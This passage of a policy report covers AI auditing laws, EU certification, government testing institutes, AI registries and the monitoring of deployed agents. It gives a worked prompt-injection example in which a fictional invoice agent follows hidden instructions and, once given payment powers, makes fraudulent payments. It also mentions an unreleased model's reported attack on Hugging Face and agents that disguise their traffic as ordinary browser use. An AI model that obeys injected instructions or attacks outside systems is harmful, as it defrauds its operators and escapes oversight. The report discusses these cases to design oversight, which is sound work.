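An auditor working under the Illinois act could also become a California IVO, which might lead readers to trust its report more. Illinois doesn't require auditors to do this, and California imposes no duty to hire an auditor. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws in both states. BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

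Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia's governor approved a law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). PRIA says the law orders a study of whether an IVO framework is feasible. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

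### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, after revising the draft whose audit requirements NetChoice had opposed. It has two levels of outside checks, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

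A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework, but the auditor wouldn't need a licence. This part copies much of the Illinois act, including the phrases "substantially complied" and "material deviations". A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. Birch, the fictional developer whose only test is an easy biology quiz, could pass the annual audit but should fail the IVO's assessment.

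The IVO process would work as follows:

1. A firm sends a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan that sets out its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would get developers to correct faults.
2. The Under Secretary grants a licence after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. The developer hires the firm and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessment covers models that the developer uses only internally.
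4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back.
5. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes are enough.

The standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is harder to judge, and more important, than whether a developer kept its promises, but the standard could produce alarming results. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and had a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes. An IVO would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk.

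The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. Officials could therefore revoke a licence before a catastrophe happened, which partly addresses the problem of rare outcomes.

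SB 813 originally protected developers from lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A specialist firm with twenty employees probably couldn't insure itself against a billion-dollar claim, so some protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers. But the Act's protection would also remove most of the financial cost of careless work, leaving the loss of the licence as the main threat.

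The bill also sets no fixed date for the first IVO assessments. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to a firm with the capacity to take on work, so the duty would never begin if no qualified firm applied.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described efforts to pass binding safeguards as stalled. The bill has some industry support. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a senior OpenAI executive had endorsed compulsory outside reviews.

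If Congress passed the bill, it would override the Illinois audit duty, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names as a target. California's rules for auditors might remain in force, because the override concerns obligations on AI developers.

### Product certifiers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems much like medical devices or lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it meets the act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. In most cases the provider does this itself:

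| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses on the act's high-risk list | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems that don't fully follow such standards, or for which none exist | A notified body |
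| AI that acts as a safety component in a product such as a medical device | Whoever the existing law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A public authority replaces the notified body for biometric systems used by the police or immigration authorities. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and these models don't go through this process.

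Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the necessary standards weren't ready. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A notified body that assesses a biometric system examines the provider's quality system (its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) and the technical documents. If the provider's tests aren't convincing, the notified body runs its own. It can get access to the trained model only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. The certificate it issues lasts for up to four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented from the start don't require one, so a system that goes on learning can change a good deal under the same certificate.

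### What the PIP certifier didn't have to check

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system, which let PIP put the European CE mark on the implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind.

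TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits in advance. It hadn't examined the company's business records or tested the implants. One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier and argued that the invoices and delivery notes would have shown which silicone PIP was buying.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to take every step needed to fulfil its obligations only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they could sue the certifier. French and German courts then reached different results in separate cases.

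The certifier assessed whether PIP had a sound procedure for making implants, and PIP deceived the certifier about whether it followed that procedure. An AI certifier could make the same mistake if a developer showed it excellent testing rules and tidy documents. To catch a skipped test like Alder's, the certifier would need a duty to examine the dated records of tests and launches, and some confidence that those records were genuine.

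The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. The AI Act's procedure for biometric systems requires periodic audits but doesn't expressly require unannounced visits.

### Government testing institutes

Public testers don't depend on developers for fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that most private auditors will never see. But they usually lack the power to make developers submit a model for testing.

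In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. It started with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to The Machine Herald's *Policy & Regulation*, it has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and is to test their models in classified environments before release. CAISI can't make a company submit a model or stop it from releasing one.

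*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that an executive order in June 2026 asked developers to submit their advanced models for voluntary review. MLex noted criticism of the administration for keeping the details private. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what a completed review means. Companies may also hesitate to refuse a review, because in the same month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to a Mythos model.

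The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to compel access to models, so it relies on agreements with developers. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The institute publishes general findings but doesn't certify that a model is safe.

The EU's AI Office is the exception. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use it to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if there may be a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The office is new to using these powers and needs staff who can match the developers' own experts.

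A 2025 bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also make Department of Energy testing compulsory for the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also moved towards compulsion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. It also asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money and access.

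In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further, outlining a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. An evaluator inside a company could examine unreleased models and watch people make decisions, much as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Over time, though, the evaluator might start to think like a colleague. American nuclear regulators face the same problem with inspectors stationed at power plants, so they move each inspector to a different plant after at most seven years.

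Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". The charge would be most convincing if the largest developers could choose the evaluators or write the tests. If a public body did both instead, it would reduce the risk of capture, although it might still hire many of its experts from those companies.

### Who checks the auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect financial auditors. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and read the working papers to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

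In 2023 the inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious gap in the evidence. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and for the four largest firms it fell from 26% to 20%. A gap in the evidence doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because the inspectors choose audits that are more likely to have problems. Still, financial auditors have detailed standards, formal qualifications and more than twenty years of experience with inspections. AI auditors have none of these, so it would be surprising if they did better.

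Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors in countries that allowed American inspectors in with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who could face an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

Inspection works less well if the auditor knows which files the inspector will open. KPMG obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections with the help of former PCAOB employees it had hired, and staff revised the paperwork for some of the audits on the lists. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay a $50 million penalty.

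The Illinois act doesn't provide for anyone to inspect auditors. Under AB 1405, California's agency may investigate an auditor after a report of misconduct, which resembles the complaint system that failed to enforce New York City's bias audits. The auditor's own employees are best placed to complain, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the repeat checks that worked in Gujarat, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings.

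### Too few auditors, and whether AI can help

Licensing auditors does not by itself create enough qualified experts. After the EU tightened its medical device rules, there were too few notified bodies to recertify products in time, and in 2023 it extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. AI also lacks the necessary testing and audit methods. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a proposed federal framework, warned that the framework's severe-risk tests and third-party audits relied on methods that nobody had yet developed.

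The shortage is manageable if regulators don't duplicate each other's work. Suppose 300 people evaluate frontier AI full time, which fits the estimate by Brundage and colleagues, and a thorough audit occupies 15 of them for a year. Auditing five developers would occupy 75 people. If Illinois, the federal government and the EU each wanted a separate audit of each developer, the audits would occupy 225, leaving only 75 for everything else, including inventing better tests.

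AI could take over some of the work. For example, a model can compare thousands of test records with launch dates, and an auditor can check any mismatch it finds. This would probably have caught Alder's missing test. Judging whether a developer's safety plan is adequate is much harder.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 50% on average, and 60% or more about one time in 25. Since this was the best of several models, its score may be partly luck. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

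Choosing between research proposals isn't the same as auditing a developer, and the experts may sometimes be wrong. But an IVO would have to make similar judgements about which safeguards are likely to work, and these results give little reason to leave those judgements to a model. Anthropic's experiment with deliberate saboteurs suggests it would be better for an AI agent to gather the evidence and a person to read it.

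The auditor would also need to choose carefully whose model it uses. If it relied on Claude to audit Anthropic, a flaw in Claude could affect both the company's work and the audit.

### Recognition across borders

Governments can save auditors' time by accepting reports written for other governments. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime if that regime's audits are at least as strict as the state's own. SB 813 requires California's agency to let companies reuse audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, where practicable. Reusing a report works only if the criteria match. An Illinois report that Alder followed its own framework wouldn't establish that Alder had met its obligations under EU law.

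Governments can recognise each other's auditors. The AI Act allows a body outside the EU to act as a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The foreign body would still apply European rules, but it wouldn't have to open a European office and hire a second team. Public testers can also work together and still reach their own conclusions. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in 2024.

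A government that relies on foreign auditors needs a way to inspect them, but this can be difficult when the evidence is secret. For more than a decade, China kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. It allowed full inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors reviewed eight audits by two firms and found serious gaps in the evidence for seven. Audits of frontier AI may contain details of how a model could help build weapons or how a company protects its weights, and governments will probably be even less willing to show such audits to a foreign inspector.

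## Public registries of AI systems and developers

A regulator can't send an auditor to a company it doesn't know about. New York City had no list of the employers that used hiring software, while the EU publishes a list of the large online platforms that must be audited.

Depending on its scope, an AI registry is supposed to list AI systems, the public bodies that use them, developers or, in California's case, auditors.

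### How registration works

A specific event triggers the duty to register, such as putting a certain kind of product on sale. The system's owner usually fills in the form. An official may check the answers or just publish them, and some answers may stay private. An owner who doesn't register may face a fine, a ban on operating or no penalty.

Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. Chinese officials use registration to decide which AI services may operate. The British government uses it to tell the public about its own tools, and can put a tool into service without registering it.

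| Register | Who files, and when | Who checks the entry | What the public sees | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU database** | The provider, before selling most systems on the high-risk list | The provider | Most fields, but nothing on police and migration uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **Chinese filings** | The company, for AI services open to the public | The internet regulator | Six basic fields | The service can't launch, or has to close |
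| **British records** | Central government bodies, for tools that affect or deal with the public | The body itself | Nearly everything | None |
| **Dutch register** | Public bodies that choose to take part | The body itself | Nearly everything | None |
| **US federal inventory** | Federal agencies, every year | The agency itself | Most fields | None |
| **Illinois list** | Large frontier developers, every year from 2027 | The act doesn't specify | The developers' names, without contact details | $1,000 a day |

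### The EU's database of high-risk systems

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must register most systems on the act's high-risk list, such as software that screens job applicants, before it sells them. The entry gives the company's name, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is on sale. The company also uploads its declaration that the system meets the act's requirements, any certificate from a notified body, and the instructions for use. Public authorities that use these systems must also register and summarise their assessment of the effects on people's rights.

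*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) notes that entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that the public can't see. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read it. Its entries are also shorter and leave out the description of the system's data and logic. Regulators can still demand the technical documents, but the register gives them the least information about some of the systems that could do people the most harm.

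AI in medical devices and other regulated products doesn't go into the database, and systems that run critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

A company can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, even though the system's use is on the list. For example, it might argue that its recruitment software only sorts applications into folders. Under the original act, the company still had to register the system and explain why it was exempt. The Commission then proposed to drop this duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments the Council adopted on 29 June 2026 kept the duty but changed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

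Keeping the requirement that exempt companies register was the right decision. Without it, a missing entry could mean either that a system was exempt or that its provider was breaking the law, as with New York's missing audits. The requirement also lets a regulator look up every company that claims an exemption and question the doubtful claims.

Most duties for systems on the high-risk list don't begin until 2 December 2027, so nobody has been able to measure how complete the database is.

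Even a complete database would leave out many algorithms that affect people's lives. In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of simple decision rules that governments use to award or reclaim benefits. The AI Act doesn't apply to such rules if they contain no AI, but a mistake in one can still deprive a family of its income.

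### China's two filings

A company that offers a generative AI product in China has to file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the service with that regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

According to Pi and colleagues, the regulator receives the company's business licence, the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, the number of monthly users and a security self-assessment. The self-assessment form depends on the type of algorithm, so a company with a recommendation system answers different questions from one with a chatbot. Developers of large models also submit their rules for labelling data, their test questions and the keywords they block.

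The public can see only each algorithm's name, type and main purpose, the names of the company and product, and a filing number. The regulator publishes these details in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search the whole register has to combine the documents first.

By November 2025 the algorithm register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, about three quarters of which had registered only one algorithm. The regulator counts generative AI services separately. By the end of February 2026, companies had filed 796 services and registered 481 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 72 services and 49 applications in March and April, bringing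 the totals to 868 and 530. Adding these figures to the 5,822 would double-count any chatbot listed in both registers.

Companies have strong reasons to file. They can't legally launch a public service without a filing number, and some app stores refuse apps that don't have one. Generative AI products must also display their number, so customers and competitors can notice when it is missing. Some cities pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per algorithm, which may attract filings for algorithms that hardly matter.

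A filing number shows that officials accepted the paperwork, but the paperwork may still be wrong. Pi and colleagues couldn't observe how officials check the submissions, and they doubt that the authorities can fully verify so much technical detail.

The Chinese system is also partly a tool of political control. The duty to file applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the lists of blocked keywords help officials control what a chatbot will discuss. A democratic government that made registration a condition of launch would need to limit the grounds on which officials could refuse it.

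Outsiders have learned a good deal from the register, even though each entry has only six fields. Pi and colleagues used it to measure how quickly generative AI spread and to identify which companies led. DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous.

### Registers of government AI

Several governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. *Designing transparency for government AI* recounts how Britain introduced its transparency records in 2021, after scandals such as the one over a 2020 algorithm that estimated exam grades and favoured pupils at private schools. In February 2024 the government made the records compulsory for central government, through policy rather than legislation.

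The requirement seems to have worked despite the lack of penalties. The register had fewer than ten records in 2022, roughly 80 in 2025 and 133 by the summer of 2026. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. This doesn't cover tools that departments hadn't identified, tools they introduced after that, or tools used by the many public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers.

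In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) measured how much of each form governments fill in. British records were almost 100% complete and Dutch ones about 84%. The US federal inventory was by far the largest of the three, with 3,611 records, but on average agencies had filled in each field for only 54.9% of them.

These percentages make short forms look better than they are. The American form covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, so an average record still contains 11 or 12 of them. Argentina's records were 100% complete, but its form covers only five of the 23.

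Few governments ask for the information that would matter most to someone harmed by an algorithm. Of the registers in the study, only the American one has a field for how to appeal a decision, and agencies often leave it blank. Only the Dutch and American registers have fields for risks, and only the French and American ones have fields for evaluation by outsiders.

A register can also leave out most systems even if its entries are perfect, and checking for this requires a separate count. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5% (about 22) were in the Dutch Algorithm Register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). Some of the unregistered systems didn't belong in the register, and 167 of the 433 were still experiments. Even if none of the 22 registered systems was an experiment,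 they made up only about 8% of the 266 in regular use.

The Dutch register has since grown from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, but many municipalities are still missing from it. In July 2025 the data protection authority found that more than half had registered nothing. In June 2026, Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) still showed no entries for about four in ten, including sizeable cities such as Maastricht and Dordrecht, while Amsterdam had 69. Some small municipalities may have little to register, but Maastricht probably has algorithms it could list.

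The data protection authority wants the government to make registration a legal duty. Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025) also calls for this, at least for high-impact algorithms. The responsible minister declined for the time being in a September 2025 letter, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's own auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

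Das and Guha found another sign that official lists are incomplete. They compared the British register with the 135 British entries in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue of government technology, and could match only six. The two lists use different definitions, and the researchers may have missed some matches, but most of the other 129 entries were still absent from the official register.

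### One police record, line by line

In 2022, two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published a record of their Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT). The record is a good example of what readers can and can't learn from a fairly detailed entry.

| Question | What a reader of the record can learn |
|---|---|
| Does the tool exist, and whose is it? | Yes, and it belongs to the two police forces |
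| What is it for? | Helping officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse |
| What information does it use? | The data sources behind it and 46 risk factors |
| Is it in use? | The entry still places it before deployment |
| Could it harm anyone? | There is no impact assessment, only a promise to provide one before deployment |
| How often is it wrong in practice? | Nothing, because the police filed the record before using the tool |
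| Is the record true? | Nothing, because no outside body had to check it |

The first three answers are useful because an expert on domestic abuse could object to some of the 46 factors, and a journalist would know which police forces to question.

The fourth answer is misleading. By 2025 the police still hadn't updated the record, and Pi and colleagues learned that the project was on hold only from other sources, including an Amnesty International report. Someone who relied on the register could easily have thought that the police were about to start using DARAT. British guidance requires bodies to update their records after a substantive change, but it lets them decide what counts as one and sets no deadline, whereas Chinese companies have ten working days to update theirs.

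Blank fields cause a different problem because they are ambiguous. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists a tool to prevent look-alike fraud, in which someone uses the identity document of a person who resembles them. In September 2025 the entry classed the tool as high-risk AI and as in use, but the impact assessment field was empty. A reader can't tell whether an assessment was never done or was done but not mentioned. A survey of 34 European registers, cited by Peljto and colleagues, recommends making public bodies explain each gap. This would take very little effort, and having to explain a missing assessment might prompt a body to do one.

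### Illinois's list of developers

Illinois will register developers instead of systems. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires the statement to include:

- all the names under which the developer does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and its Illinois offices
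- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds at least 5% or did so in the past five years, and for a listed company only those who hold at least 50%
- three people whom officials can contact

The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changes materially or the developer transfers ownership of a model. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. The act doesn't make clear whether the list will name the owners.

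A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company the rule covers. The fine may still be enough to get companies to file, because filing is easy and reveals little that a company would want to hide.

Illinois's emergency management agency can ask for more information, but the act doesn't require developers to list their models. The public list will therefore show which companies are large frontier developers, but not how many models they have or what those models can do. It would have included OpenAI, but not the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

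The contact details could have been more useful. OpenAI took five days to come forward after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An official with three named contacts for every large developer could have called all the developers on the first morning. Tracing the attack without the developers' help would have been much harder and might have required identifiers for individual agents.

The list should also become more valuable as the industry grows. Anyone can keep track of about five frontier developers, but if there were fifty, some of them owned through several layers of companies, officials would need the ownership records to know whom they were dealing with.

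### Who uses the registers

The evidence suggests that citizens and watchdogs get little from registers, though supporters often present them as a service to citizens. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) found that neither campaign groups nor oversight authorities considered the Dutch registers useful. Public bodies chose what to disclose, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

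Watchdogs sometimes use a register as a starting point. Pi and colleagues mention that Amnesty International drew on the British records when it investigated police algorithms. But watchdogs then need documents that the register doesn't contain. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, asked two municipalities for their documents on assessing algorithms, and neither provided them within the legal deadline. One of the two was Utrecht, which has among the most entries in the Dutch register.

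Registers may mainly benefit the bodies that fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen calls the Dutch registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", because officials who have to write down a system's legal basis and risks may discover that nobody has thought about them. An official at the Dutch competition and consumer regulator told Digital Government that the national register had prompted the agency to update and expand its own internal list. Digital Government is a government website and is unlikely to publish complaints about a government register, but the official's account is consistent with what Nieuwenhuizen found.

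### Three objections and a reply

Peljto and colleagues describe some critics who call registers "ethics theater" and think they are worse than useless because they make an organisation look accountable when it isn't. A register full of blank fields and harmless chatbots deserves the name, but the problem is mostly with how governments run their registers. In 2022, the House of Lords committee on justice and home affairs recommended regular reviews of the British entries and a penalty for missing or incomplete ones. Neither existed when Pi and colleagues examined the register.

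A more serious objection is that registers miss the most harmful uses. When Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in 2020, they listed mostly uncontroversial services and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The EU hides police and migration systems from the public, and the American inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. If registration is voluntary, the organisations with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. Mandatory registration helps with companies, but governments write the rules for their own registers and can exempt systems that would embarrass them.

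There can also be good reasons for secrecy. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets British bodies withhold information that could endanger people, hamper law enforcement, harm someone's business or help people game a process. The Dutch register includes an algorithm that helps decide whether the tax authority accepts an income tax return without a closer look. If the entry gave the exact rules, dishonest taxpayers could tailor their returns to avoid that closer look.

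This is a good reason to withhold an algorithm's rules, but not to conceal that it exists. Knowing that Hampshire's police had built DARAT would not help anyone evade its assessment. A government could publish the name, owner and purpose of most police systems, keep the technical details for regulators, and fully exempt only the few systems whose very existence is secret. The EU's restricted section instead hides the whole entry.

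The best argument for registers is that regulators have to find AI systems before they can inspect them. The Dutch data protection authority accepts that registration isn't a goal in itself, but treats it as the first step towards checking anything else. Even a poor entry gives an inspector a name and an address, and prosecutors can use a false entry as written evidence.

But a register that relies on self-reporting lists only the systems whose owners come forward. To find the others, a regulator needs to compare the register with a second source, such as the Court of Audit's survey, complaints from the public or records of what governments buy. China has a simpler solution, because app stores and customers can see when a product has no registration number. Democracies could copy this part without the political controls. If governments refused to pay for unregistered AI systems, suppliers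 would have a strong reason to make sure their customers registered them.

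## Checking AI agents after they are deployed

An audit report on an AI agent can go out of date even faster than an entry in a register. The agent's model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions can each change within days, but a yearly audit tests only the combination that exists at the time.

### An agent that gains payment powers

Cedar, a fictional company, uses an AI agent to handle invoices. In January the agent can read emails, compare invoices with orders and draft replies, which an employee sends. An auditor tests it with 100 invoices that contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and the agent follows the instructions in three of them. The auditor reports a minor fault, because the worst result is an odd draft that the employee deletes.

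In March Cedar lets the agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval. Nobody changes the model, and the agent is just as likely to follow hidden instructions as before. But someone who sends Cedar 100 invoices with hidden instructions can now expect about three payments, worth up to $15,000 in total. The January report is still accurate about the agent as the auditor tested it, but Cedar now uses the agent with broader permissions, and the next yearly audit is ten months away.

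The auditor couldn't easily have tested every possible version in January. With two models, three sets of instructions and five tools that Cedar can each switch on or off, there are 2 × 3 × 2⁵ = 192 combinations, before counting differences in memory and spending limits.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that tests before release don't account for what users later do with a system, such as connecting it to new tools. They want regulators and others to be able to find out who uses agents, where, why and how. They assess three ways of doing this: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

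### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers searched for 45 pieces of public information on each agent, up to the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three.

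Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent and not just its model. A card for the model inside Cedar's agent would not describe the agent's power to make payments.

These figures count agents, and some developers have several agents in the index. They may also understate how much testing takes place, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and got substantive comments from the developers of just four agents. But the index leaves out agents that companies use only internally, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

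For many business agents, no single company can test everything, because the seller of the agent-building software can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

### Tying an agent to a responsible person

An agent identifier lets other people, or their software, know that they are dealing with an AI agent, and sometimes which one. Chan and colleagues describe three design choices: which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it and how specific it is. An investigator needs to know which agent was involved, but someone who only wants to know whether they are chatting with a machine doesn't.

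*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, and suggests this would be most useful for systems that make payments or contact people. It compares such an identifier to that of a particular Boeing 747, which can also lead to information about other 747s.

An identifier is much more useful if it leads to someone who is responsible for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes credentials that could do this. For Cedar, they might work as follows:

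1. Cedar's finance director and the agent each get a digital identity.
2. The director signs a credential that names the agent and lets it pay invoices of up to $5,000 until 30 June.
3. The agent sends the credential with every payment request.
4. The bank checks the signature, the amount and the date, and refuses any request that doesn't fit.
5. If a payment goes wrong, the bank can trace it to the director, who can cancel the credential before it expires.

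*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends time-limited credentials that the agent can't transfer. It also recommends that deployers reconfirm credentials when the agent or its model changes, so replacing Cedar's model would require a new check.

Companies have begun to build some tools for checking deployed AI agents, mostly for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's permission in a signed document tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate an agent. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for how agents check out at online shops.

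When Staufer and colleagues looked, only seven of the 30 agents published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Six made their traffic look like that of an ordinary person using Chrome.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. Even a genuine identifier shows only who is responsible for an agent, not whether it will behave well.

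### Keeping a record of what agents do

If an agent makes a bad payment, an investigator would want to know what the agent read, what it did next and whose permission it used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields a log should have when one agent gives work to another. They include the identities of both agents, the task, the permissions, the time, the outcome and the earlier task that led to this one.

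Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company running an agent and the services the agent uses should keep logs. In Cedar's case, the bank's log would show the payments and Cedar's log would show which invoice triggered each one. If Cedar deleted an embarrassing entry, the bank would still have a record of the payment.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires a record of the full chain of actions, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also recommends identifiers that distinguish copies of the same agent, which would have made it easier to count the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, and companies will generally have to keep them for at least six months. The requirement would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that pays invoices.

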